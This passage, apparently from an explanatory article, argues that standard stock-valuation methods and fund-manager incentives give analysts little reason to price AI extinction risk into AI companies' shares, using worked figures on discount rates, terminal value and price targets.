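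That is a large difference, but raising the required return from 10 to 11 percent has nearly the same effect. Analysts often disagree by a percentage point for ordinary reasons, so a separate adjustment for extinction would disappear among the other guesses. The loss also falls mostly on payments in the distant future, which analysts usually combine into one figure called the terminal value. In the $20 billion example, payments after the first ten years make up 63 percent of the total. (One of Semafor's jokes is that "terminal" is not a word the company wants in anyone's head.)

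Many analysts instead value a company by comparing it with similar ones. If its competitors' shares sell for 30 times their yearly profits, an analyst might value the company's shares at 30 times its own profits. Extinction would destroy all the companies, so the risk of it doesn't affect the comparison. Any discount investors apply for that risk is already in the competitors' share prices, so the analyst never has to think about it.

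The time horizon also matters, because banks often publish a target for a share's price in 12 months. Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent within the decade is about 1 percent a year if the risk is spread evenly. Fully accounting for it would lower a $100 target to $99, and few analysts would discuss human extinction to explain a $1 difference.

Fund managers have an even weaker incentive to consider extinction risk. Clients usually judge them against a share index, and if everyone dies, the fund and the index both lose everything, even if the manager avoided AI shares. If the fear is not justified, avoiding those shares may lose the manager clients. A manager may therefore buy them despite being as frightened as anyone else.

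New regulation or a damaged reputation would hurt some companies more than others, so analysts have good reason to study these risks. For example, if a law caused a 90-day delay to a product that brings in $50 billion a year, the company would lose about $12 billion in revenue. An analyst can include that loss in a forecast and recommend a competitor that the law would not affect. Extinction would make every company's shares worthless, so it gives analysts no similar reason to recommend one company over another.
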